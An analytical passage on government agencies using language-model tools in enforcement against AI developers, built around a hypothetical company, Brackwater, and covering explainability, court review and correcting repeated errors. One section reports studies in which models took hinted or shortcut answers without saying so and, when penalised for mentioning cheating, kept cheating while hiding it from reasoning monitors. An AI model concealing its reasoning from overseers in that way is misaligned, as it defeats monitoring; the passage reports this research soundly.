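American scholars disagree about whether an agency can properly use a model whose workings nobody can see. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), argued that existing law allows it. They distinguished letting the public look inside government from giving the public reasons, and thought the law mostly requires reasons. On their view, an agency can meet that requirement by explaining what it designed an algorithm to predict and which data it used, and by showing through testing that the algorithm works. It doesn't have to trace how the model reached each result. Officials rely in much the same way on laboratory instruments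 whose physics few of them could explain.

"A black box system offers no notice," says Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026). He and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin want agencies to use "glass box" systems, which list the factors behind a prediction and the weight of each. He adds that such systems perform as well as opaque ones. One of his examples is Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after facial recognition software matched his picture to security footage. Arteaga won a court order for information about the software, but spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while he fought for it.

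Coglianese and Lehr wrote before ChatGPT, and their argument fits language models less well than the models they had in mind. An agency that trains its own model to predict breaches can say what it built the model to do, but a company trains a general language model for other purposes, and the agency then adds a prompt. The agency can still measure how often the tool is right across all 400 files, but that figure doesn't explain why Brackwater's file failed.

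Garrett's proposal has a different problem. Nobody has built a glass box that can read a 200-page technical file as well as a language model can. His claim about equal performance holds up best for data that fits in a spreadsheet, such as a defendant's age and past arrests. An agency could give each file a transparent score, with one point for each chapter the law requires, and Brackwater would see which chapter lost it a point. But something still has to decide whether page 212 counts as "the results of its evaluation", and if a language model does that, the score depends on an opaque judgment.

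So the better answer depends on the tool. If an agency ranks hundreds of small providers by numbers such as user counts, complaints and late filings, it has little excuse for an opaque model, because an interpretable one is available and probably about as good. Verboeket and van den Brink report that a Dutch statute on data-sharing partnerships, some of which look for criminal or untaxed assets, already prohibits algorithms whose results people can't trace and verify.

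When a language model reads documents, the main question is whether an official can check its claim without trusting it. A claim that something is in the file is easy to check, because the official opens one page. A claim that something is missing takes much longer, because the official has to read the whole file and make sure it is complete. Brackwater's flag was a claim of this second kind, and the official's check went wrong on whether the file was complete. A claim that something is "inadequate" may be impossible to check this way, because it is a judgment. For such claims, Coglianese and Lehr's error rates reveal too little about the individual company and Garrett's glass box doesn't exist, so the official has to make the judgment and write the reasons.

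### Why the tool's own explanation may be wrong

An official may be tempted to ask the model why it flagged Brackwater and paste its fluent answer into the decision.

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by producing likely text piece by piece, so the explanation need not match the computation behind the flag. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, gives a small-scale example by tracing how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

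The reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer isn't reliable enough to quote as a reason for a finding, though it ought to be more reliable than an account written afterwards. In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time.

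Google's "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes how training can make this worse. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The drop in open discussion therefore didn't mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers had reported the same pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

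An agency that buys a hosted model usually won't know whether something similar happened in the model's training. The agency can also create a milder version of the problem itself. If staff try ten prompts and keep the one whose explanations sound most like a lawyer's, they have selected for persuasive writing, and the explanations may have nothing to do with why the tool flags files.

A better check is to change the feature given as the reason for the flag. Suppose the tool's explanation for flagging 20 files is that they contained no evaluation results. Staff add a proper results chapter to a copy of each file and run the tool again. If 14 flags disappear, the explanation was probably right for those files. The missing chapter can't be the only reason for the other 6 flags, so those files need a closer look. Some may have a second fault.

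How a machine came to flag a developer matters little if an official has confirmed the breach. A resentful former employee can also report a real violation for bad reasons. It matters a great deal when the agency decides first and looks for reasons afterwards. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed that officials had settled on the question and then gone looking for a justification. Courts seldom look behind an agency's stated reasons like that. But an agency that acts on a score and then has a language model write the grounds would leave a log of doing what the Court objected to.

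### Reasons that failed

India's tax authority assesses many returns "facelessly", meaning that the taxpayer never meets the officer. In March 2025 it assessed the income of the company KMG Wires at 279.1 million rupees, against the 30.9 million the company had declared, as ThePrint reported. KMG Wires challenged the assessment, and on 6 October the Bombay High Court quashed it in *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025).

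In *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC*, the tax officer had cited court decisions that don't exist. The judges warned that officials with court-like powers must verify AI results and not rely on them blindly. The order had other faults. It rejected some of the company's purchases because a supplier had not answered the tax office's letter, but according to the headnote, the supplier had sent a detailed reply with documents that confirmed the sale. The officer had also added income without showing the company the calculation or warning it beforehand.

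The judges sent the case back to be decided again and told the officer to give KMG Wires at least seven days' notice of any judgments the new order would rely on, according to LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment*. The ruling doesn't bind courts outside India, but it is more relevant to AI developers than most of the precedents because the losing agency was trying to take money from a company with lawyers. The ignored reply also matches Brackwater's situation almost exactly. In both cases, the company or its supplier had sent the evidence, and the agency wrote in its decision that it was missing.

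Similar failures have occurred elsewhere. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on an automated system for penalising jobseekers. An academic had found that the report contained references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from the judge in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. The same month, two US federal judges admitted that staff had used AI to help draft orders containing errors, which the judges had already withdrawn.

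Two other American examples concern agencies, though neither is an enforcement case. In 2025 government staff asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities counted as diversity programmes, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words. Government Executive reports that the practice came to light through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. Even a correct answer of that length could hardly show a rational connection between facts and choice. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes a complaint in which a student legal group alleges that the US Department of Education appears to have used AI to review and answer public comments. The allegation is unproven, and Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in making rules. If the allegation is true, the department has the same problem as in Elf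 Aquitaine, because an agency that hasn't considered an argument can't give its reasons for rejecting it.

An official can still use a language model to tidy the prose of a decision or to look for gaps in it. Someone then has to check every case, page and figure the draft cites, which takes an hour or two for a short decision. The officer in the KMG Wires case could have found in minutes that the cited judgments didn't exist.

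### Two decisions about Brackwater

Suppose the regulator ignores Brackwater's reply about page 212 and issues this decision:

> Our automated compliance system, which is 90 per cent accurate, found that Brackwater's technical documentation does not comply with Article 53 of the AI Act. The explanation it generated was that the documentation "lacks sufficient rigour and detail in key areas". We have considered Brackwater's observations, but they do not alter this conclusion. Brackwater must pay a fine of €200,000.

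This decision should fail in any of the legal systems above. It doesn't identify what the file lacks. The 90 per cent figure is true of the tool but badly misleading about Brackwater, because only about a third of the tool's flags are right. The quoted sentence may have nothing to do with why the tool flagged the file, and it would fit almost any document. Brackwater sent the missing page and got no answer. The decision also lacks the finding of intent or negligence that Article 101 requires, and gives no reason for the amount. The regulator's lawyers may well have good answers to some of these points, but a court would probably refuse to hear them so late.

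Now change the facts. The regulator opens the complete file, finds page 212, and sees that the results there describe an older version of the model. It withdraws its first accusation, sends Brackwater a new one and waits for the reply. It could then write:

> Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires a provider to keep its technical documentation up to date, including the results of the model's evaluation. Brackwater released version 2 of its model on 3 June 2026, but the only results in the documentation it sent us on 2 September, on page 212, are dated 14 January and describe version 1. An official read the complete signed file and found no results for version 2. Brackwater replied that the two versions are almost identical, so the old results still apply. We do not accept this because, according to its release notes of 3 June, it retrained the model on new data and version 2 can carry out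 tasks that version 1 could not. We find that Brackwater acted negligently because its own release checklist requires new evaluation results before a launch, and its staff marked that step "later". We set the fine at €15,000 because the breach lasted about three months, Brackwater supplied the missing results nine days after our letter, and it has not broken the rules before. We first examined this file because a language-model tool reported that it contained no evaluation results. That report was wrong, and we do not rely on it.

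Brackwater and a judge can both check every sentence of this finding against a document Brackwater already has. The finding may still be overturned on appeal, for instance if the release notes exaggerated the changes, but the dispute would be about the model and the file, and nobody would need the tool's error rate or an explanation of how it works.

When the evidence is an automated test of the developer's model, the agency can't leave the tool out of its reasons, because the score is the fact it relies on. It has to explain why the test is reliable, including the prompts, the scoring, the margin for chance and what an official found on reading the answers. It should also describe the answers. A company can dispute a finding that "the model gave usable instructions in 120 of 1,000 attempts, and two officials read all 120", but it has little to dispute if the decision says only that "the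 model scored 88 per cent".

In cases that rest on documents, an official can test a draft decision by deleting every sentence that mentions the tool. The first decision about Brackwater would then contain only a fine and a dismissal of Brackwater's reply, while the second would lose only a short paragraph of history.

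## Court review and the correction of repeated errors

Suppose the regulator issued the first of those two decisions, which fined Brackwater €200,000 and ignored page 212, even though that page contains the results the law requires. To have a court cancel the fine, Brackwater's lawyers must first show that the agency's decision is final, because courts mostly don't review the steps that lead to a decision.

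### When a developer can sue

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a company challenge "final agency action" in court. Under the modern test, which the Supreme Court set in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has completed its decision-making and the result settles someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. Hickman (2023) notes that the Court presented this test as a summary of existing law. But some earlier cases had treated an action as final if it had an immediate practical effect on a company, and the Congressional Research Service writes that *Bennett* effectively replaced that approach. A developer that loses its biggest customer because of an FTC investigation therefore probably can't sue the agency yet.

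Michael and Chantell Sackett filled part of their Idaho lot with dirt and rock to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the lot was protected wetland, ordered them to restore it and refused them a hearing. By the government's account, they risked up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed, and they couldn't get to court until the agency chose to sue them. In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let them sue at once. The EPA had invited the couple to discuss any mistakes informally, but the Court held that an order isn't tentative merely because the agency might change its mind. It also called the presumption of judicial review "a repudiation of the principle that efficiency of regulation conquers all".

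A letter telling a developer to take its model offline by Friday or face daily penalties would look much like the Sacketts' order, but a flag or a request for documents would not. Challenges to the agency itself are an exception. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let a company argue in an ordinary federal court, before the FTC had finished its case, that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional. A developer arguing that the FTC's software is unreliable would have to wait until the agency's case was over.

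EU law draws a similar line. The European Parliament and Council require the AI Office to mention the right to court review when it demands information by formal decision, but not when it makes a simple request. A company that receives a reviewable decision has two months to sue in the General Court, the EU's lower court, plus ten days the court's rules add for distance. If the Commission notified Brackwater of the fine on Monday 8 March 2027, the last day to sue would be Tuesday 18 May, and the court nearly always rejects late suits. Suing doesn't suspend the fine. In competition cases the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment, but a five-person company may struggle to get one.

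### Which body may impose the penalty

*Jarkesy* began in 2013, when the Securities and Exchange Commission accused a fund manager of fraud before one of its own judges. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to a jury, which put many other agencies' fines in doubt. In a 2026 case about mobile phone companies, the Court explained how far that ruling goes.

AT&T and Verizon sold access to their customers' location data. One buyer let police look up people's locations if they uploaded a warrant or similar document, and a Missouri sheriff reportedly got results by uploading irrelevant papers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both paid and then sued, arguing that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury. One appeals court agreed and another did not.

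On 4 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*. The FCC can't seize assets to collect a fine, interest doesn't accrue, and the agency can't hold an unpaid order against a company in later proceedings. To get the money, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury without relying on the FCC's findings. The orders therefore weren't binding, and the companies had no right to a jury at that stage. By contrast, the securities regulator could dock its targets' wages without a jury having heard the case.

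AT&T and Verizon had paid more than $100 million on orders that turned out to be optional. The Court left open whether they can recover the money. Justice Thomas, dissenting, noted that the orders had directed them to pay within 30 days. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025) shows that the Court denied rehearing on 17 August. Sprint and T-Mobile have asked the Court to hear their challenge to fines of about $12 million and $80 million from the same investigation. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sprint Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) lists their petition for the justices' conference of 4 December.

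No US agency has power like the FCC's over AI developers in general, but the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) points out that Congress could copy the design for other regulators. A developer fined under such a law could pay and ask an appeals court to review the agency's record, with deference on the facts, or refuse to pay and wait for a suit that may never come. If its complaint is about the tool, refusing looks better, because the government would have to persuade a jury that the tool works and the judge would owe no deference to the agency's reading of the law. The Supreme Court settled the question of deference on the law for ordinary federal trial courts in *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025), according to Oyez.

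Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, argue that federal agencies can't yet gather the reliable, authenticated evidence about algorithmic systems needed to win a civil trial. They add that an agency must look able to win at trial to get a meaningful settlement. Their proposed remedy includes a board that would produce evidence fit for trial.

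The federal right to a jury in civil cases doesn't bind state courts. California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that judges, not juries, decide civil penalty cases under the state's unfair competition law, so a judge may well decide SB 53 cases too.

| Route | Where the developer gets a court | How the court treats the agency's facts | Power over the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
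| AI Act fines | General Court, after the fine | Checks them closely for the errors the company raises | Can cancel, reduce or increase it |
| FTC order to stop a practice | Federal appeals court | Accepts them if substantial evidence supports them | No fine at this stage |
| FTC penalty for breaking an order | Federal trial court, before paying | The government must prove the breach, but the original order stands | Court sets it, up to the legal maximum |
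| FCC-style fine, if the company refuses to pay | Federal trial court, before paying | Ignores them | The government collects only if it wins |
| California and New York AI laws | State court, before paying | The attorney general must prove them | Court sets it, up to the legal maximum |

### How hard American courts look

A federal court reviewing an agency's decision normally relies on the administrative record, meaning the documents and data the agency had when it decided. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Supreme Court told lower courts not to build a new record. How closely a court examines the decision depends on the kind of question.

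Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they defer much more to agencies' technical judgment. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court let the nuclear regulator assume, when licensing power stations, that stored waste would never leak, because this was a prediction at the edge of scientific knowledge. The Court went further in May 2025, after the D.C. Circuit had found fault with an environmental study of a new 88-mile railway in Utah. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the D.C. Circuit had not given the agency the substantial deference that environmental law requires.

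The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* treats *Loper Bright* and *Seven County* as complementary: courts decide the law, and agencies lead on questions such as how much modelling is enough. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the ruling went beyond precedent by deferring to agencies on almost every choice in an environmental study. It also argues that the ordinary standard should still apply when an agency fails to consider a relevant factor or explain itself.

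An AI regulator will surely cite *Seven County* to defend a benchmark. That is fair for choices such as how many prompts to use, but the statute in that case only required an agency to study effects before approving a project and did not punish anyone. Many errors in a flag can also be found without technical judgment. For example, a judge can count pages to check whether the agency's copy stopped at page 200.

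### Computer models that did not fit the facts

Courts' deference to agencies has limits even on modelling, as the D.C. Circuit showed in two cases against the EPA. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the agency had classed an industrial chemical called MDI as a high-risk air pollutant using a general model of how gases spread, although MDI hardly evaporates at ordinary temperatures. The court held that a model is arbitrary if it has no rational relationship to the reality it is meant to represent, and that the EPA hadn't justified using this one for MDI.

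*Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998) concerned waste from aluminium smelting. The EPA used a laboratory test to predict how much poison would leak from the treated waste in a landfill. Liquid from an actual landfill contained far more arsenic and fluoride than the test had predicted, and the agency kept the test even though it knew this. The court threw out the treatment standard that depended on the test.

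Officials who use language-model tools can make both mistakes. An agency that validated its tool on two-page English excerpts and then ran it on a 300-page German file needs evidence that the tool works on such files. If the agency scores a model with a benchmark while holding customer logs that show quite different behaviour, it faces the same problem as in *Columbia Falls* and must explain the gap or stop relying on the score. The two rulings don't require a perfect fit, and they concerned general standards rather than fines. A judge also can't order extra checks, such as a second model, just because they seem wise, since the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts generally may not add procedures that no law requires.

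### How hard the EU courts look

European judges start from a different concern, because the Commission both accuses companies and fines them. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this kind of arrangement on condition that a court can later review all the facts and law. The EU courts therefore can't defer to the Commission on difficult questions just because it has the experts.

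The leading case on complex assessments is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval dominated the market for drinks cartons and wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal, predicting that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to push Sidel's machines. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some latitude in economic matters, but held that judges must still check its evidence. The evidence must be accurate, reliable and consistent, include everything relevant, and be able to support the conclusion, and the Commission's prediction failed that test.

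A €200,000 fine based on Brackwater's flag would fail that test too. The copy was incomplete, so the evidence omitted relevant information, and a tool whose flags are right one time in three can't support a finding on its own. But the company has to raise these points. In *KME* and *Chalkor* (2011), two copper-tube cartel cases, the Court of Justice required courts to review the law and facts in depth but left it to the company to identify the errors. If Brackwater's application complained only about the tool's error rate, the judges might never check whether the copy was complete.

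The EU courts have what the AI Act calls unlimited jurisdiction over the amount of the fine, under Article 101 for models and Article 75c for AI systems. Judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own and take account of later facts. This power is useful when a tool has produced a bad estimate, because Article 101 ties the amount to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. In the earlier example, the estimate from a sample was at least 1.18 million violations, but the true total was 625,000. A court that accepted the breach but not the count could reduce the fine.

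EU courts can also use their unlimited jurisdiction to raise a fine. In 2007 the General Court slightly increased BASF's fine in a vitamin cartel case, so a developer that sues over the amount takes a small risk. But this jurisdiction covers only the penalty. The Court of Justice held in *Galp Energía* (2016) that judges can't use it to find conduct that the Commission's decision had not established.

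### What the record must hold

An agency that relies on a tool's output has to keep the material that the accused developer needs to rerun it, such as the prompt, the model version and the exact input. A court needs more, because it has to judge whether the agency acted reasonably on the day it decided. The record should also contain:

- the test results the agency had by that date, including complaints about wrong flags and what staff did about them;
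- a note of who opened the original file, when, and whether they saw the flag first;
- the developer's reply, matched to the paragraph of the decision that answers each point;
- the date of each run on the developer's file and the reason for any change of prompt or version;
- a digital fingerprint of each file.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, so a judge can confirm that the file in court is the one the tool read. Under *Chenery*, an agency can't defend a decision with better reasons it came up with afterwards, and a judge can use a hash made on the day of the decision to check which reasons and data existed then.

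Agencies also have to keep this evidence for longer than they may expect. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, investigative steps can extend the five-year limit for fining a model provider to ten years, and court cases can extend it further. Evidence from a test in 2026 could therefore still matter in 2038.

### If the tool can't repeat its answer

Changes to the software, or its loss, create a difficulty when the tool's output is part of the evidence. They don't affect a finding that stands without the tool, like the €15,000 decision in the last section.

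If the vendor has retired the model, an American court will normally judge the stored output and test results, because it reviews a record and doesn't rerun experiments. The developer can argue that the agency has taken away its chance to retest, as air traffic controllers did when their urine samples were destroyed. In the EU, a missing model hurts the Commission more, because the Commission has to prove the breach and doubt favours the company.

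If the vendor has updated the model and the new version still flags the file, the agency can't use that result to defend the old decision. If the new version doesn't flag the file, the agency can't properly ignore that result. The EPA lost *Columbia Falls* because it kept using a test after the test's predictions had failed. Either version of the model could be wrong, so an official should review the file to find out which.

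If the same version of a tool gives different answers on the same file, the amount of variation matters. If a tool flags a borderline file 60 per cent of the time, two runs on that file will disagree 48 per cent of the time. A single flag is then little better than a coin toss, and a record of only one run would not show this. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model more consistent, though hosted models can still vary a little.

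The same reasoning applies to a repeated test of a developer's model. If the model that gave usable pathogen instructions in 120 of 1,000 attempts gives them in 95 on a rerun, the Commission's case still holds, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 14. If the rerun gives 60, the drop is almost certainly not due to chance, and the Commission has to find out whether the model, the prompts or the filters changed.

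### Tests with the provider's logs switched off

If the Commission used Article 2(3) of its implementing regulation to have the provider's logging disabled during the pathogen test, the Commission holds the only record of the 1,000 attempts. A provider that suspects the testers changed the system prompt then has no logs of its own to check.

EU courts assess whether evidence is reliable and don't exclude it merely because only one side holds it. A complete transcript with dates and settings might well satisfy them. But *Tetra Laval* requires judges to check that evidence is accurate and complete, which they can hardly do if the Commission kept only the 120 bad answers. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep its own transcripts or specify for how long. If the transcripts are missing, the courts should decide the disputed point against the Commission.

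The Commission may have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that thinks an order goes too far should object when the access decision arrives. That decision is probably reviewable in its own right, and a company that waits two years for the fine may be too late to challenge it. The provider can also keep records that don't track the testers, such as which version its servers were running during the evaluation.

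The Commission could protect its evidence without showing anyone its prompts. At the end of each day of testing, it could send the provider the number of requests and a fingerprint of that day's full transcript, which reveals nothing about the questions. If the case goes ahead, the provider's outside experts can recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has edited the transcript since. The daily totals would also show whether the Commission ran 5,000 attempts and reported only the worst 1,000 in its findings.

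For AI systems, by contrast, Article 75a lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the office needs to assess compliance. A company whose chatbot runs on its own model could receive both orders and should ask in writing which one covers the testers' conversations.

### What a court can order

An American court that finds a decision unlawful usually sets it aside (vacatur) and sends the case back to the agency (remand). Sometimes it sends the case back but leaves the decision in force meanwhile. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, thinks the 2025 ruling could be read as implicitly endorsing that practice, which the Supreme Court has never ruled on. Leaving a decision in force makes sense for a half-built railway but little sense for a fine, since the agency can wait for its money. The developer also has to show that the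 error mattered, and page 212 shows this for Brackwater.

In the EU, the General Court can annul the decision, and the Commission must then do what is necessary to comply with the judgment, but it may be able to impose the fines again. The Court of Justice annulled the PVC cartel decision in June 1994 because the commissioners hadn't adopted it properly. Six weeks later, the Commission adopted the same fines again, and the EU courts largely upheld them. A court can also annul only the fine. In 2022, the General Court cancelled Intel's €1.06 billion fine because it couldn't tell how much of it was for the conduct that the Commission had proved. The Commission fined Intel €376 million for that conduct in 2023, and the General Court cut the new fine to €237 million in December 2025.

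A company that has paid gets its money back with interest. The Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Telekom* (2024) that the rate is the European Central Bank's refinancing rate plus 3.5 percentage points. If the central bank's rate were 2 per cent, Brackwater would receive €22,000 in interest on its €200,000 after two years.

### The other 55 companies

Suppose the regulator sends the same kind of decision to all 56 flagged companies, fining each €200,000, although only 18 broke the rule. Six of the 38 compliant companies, including Brackwater, sue and win because the upload system had cut off their files. The regulator still holds €6.4 million in fines from the other 32 compliant companies.

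When one developer wins in court, the judgment probably doesn't oblige the agency to refund penalties that other developers paid without suing. After several pulp producers won the *Woodpulp* case in 1993, a group of Swedish producers that had paid their fines without suing asked the Commission for refunds. In *AssiDomän Kraft* (1999), the Court of Justice held that the Commission didn't have to re-examine their cases. American law offers no more relief. Under *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the government can lose an issue against one party and argue it again against another. Courts also won't usually review an agency's refusal to reopen a closed case unless the company brings new evidence or circumstances have changed. A newly discovered fault in the tool might qualify.

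The AI Act's rules also tend to favour the Commission. It can reopen a case that it closed in a provider's favour, but neither Article 75b nor the implementing regulation requires it to reopen a fine because its own tool was wrong.

Appeals are a poor way to correct a repeated error. Many small companies will pay €200,000 rather than risk a long case. They cannot know that 37 others had the same experience, although the regulator knows or can find out. Robodebt ended with refunds to hundreds of thousands of people and MiDAS with refunds to thousands, but only after years of litigation.

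Massachusetts offers a better model. Annie Dookhan, a state chemist, had faked drug tests for years, and more than 20,000 convictions depended on her work. In *Bridgeman* (2017), the state's highest court gave prosecutors 90 days to drop every case that they couldn't or wouldn't prove again without her tests. They dropped more than 21,000. A developer couldn't demand the same from a judge, because that court supervised the whole state's criminal justice system and prison is far worse than a fine. An agency can still adopt the same default and drop each finding unless officials can prove it without the faulty tool.

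1. On the day it learns of the fault, the agency stops using the tool and stops collecting the fines. It also tells any court with a related case pending.
2. It copies the model version, prompts, logs and all 400 files as the tool received them. If engineers repair the upload system first, they may erase the evidence of which files it cut.
3. It writes to all 50 companies that didn't sue, before it knows which of them were compliant. The letter explains the fault and gives the page count of the agency's copy, so some companies will find their mistake the same day.
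4. It puts the cases in order of harm. A company that has taken its model off the market comes first, then small companies that have paid, then everyone else.
5. An official who didn't sign the original decision reads each complete file without seeing the flag. At two days a file, four officials need five weeks.
6. It withdraws the 32 wrong decisions, repays the money with interest and publishes each correction where it published the fine. Article 75d requires the AI Office to name the companies it penalises, so a quiet refund would leave the accusation online.
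7. For the 18 companies that did break the rule, it sends new preliminary findings and hears the replies, because the old decisions gave no proper reasons. Some of these fines will probably fall.
8. It tests the repaired tool on real files before using it again.

The agency should not reopen only the cases that look like Brackwater's. If the cut-off upload caused 18 of the 32 remaining errors and the tool misread tables in the other 14, a search for files longer than 200 pages would miss those 14 companies, and the agency would keep €2.8 million that it had no right to collect.
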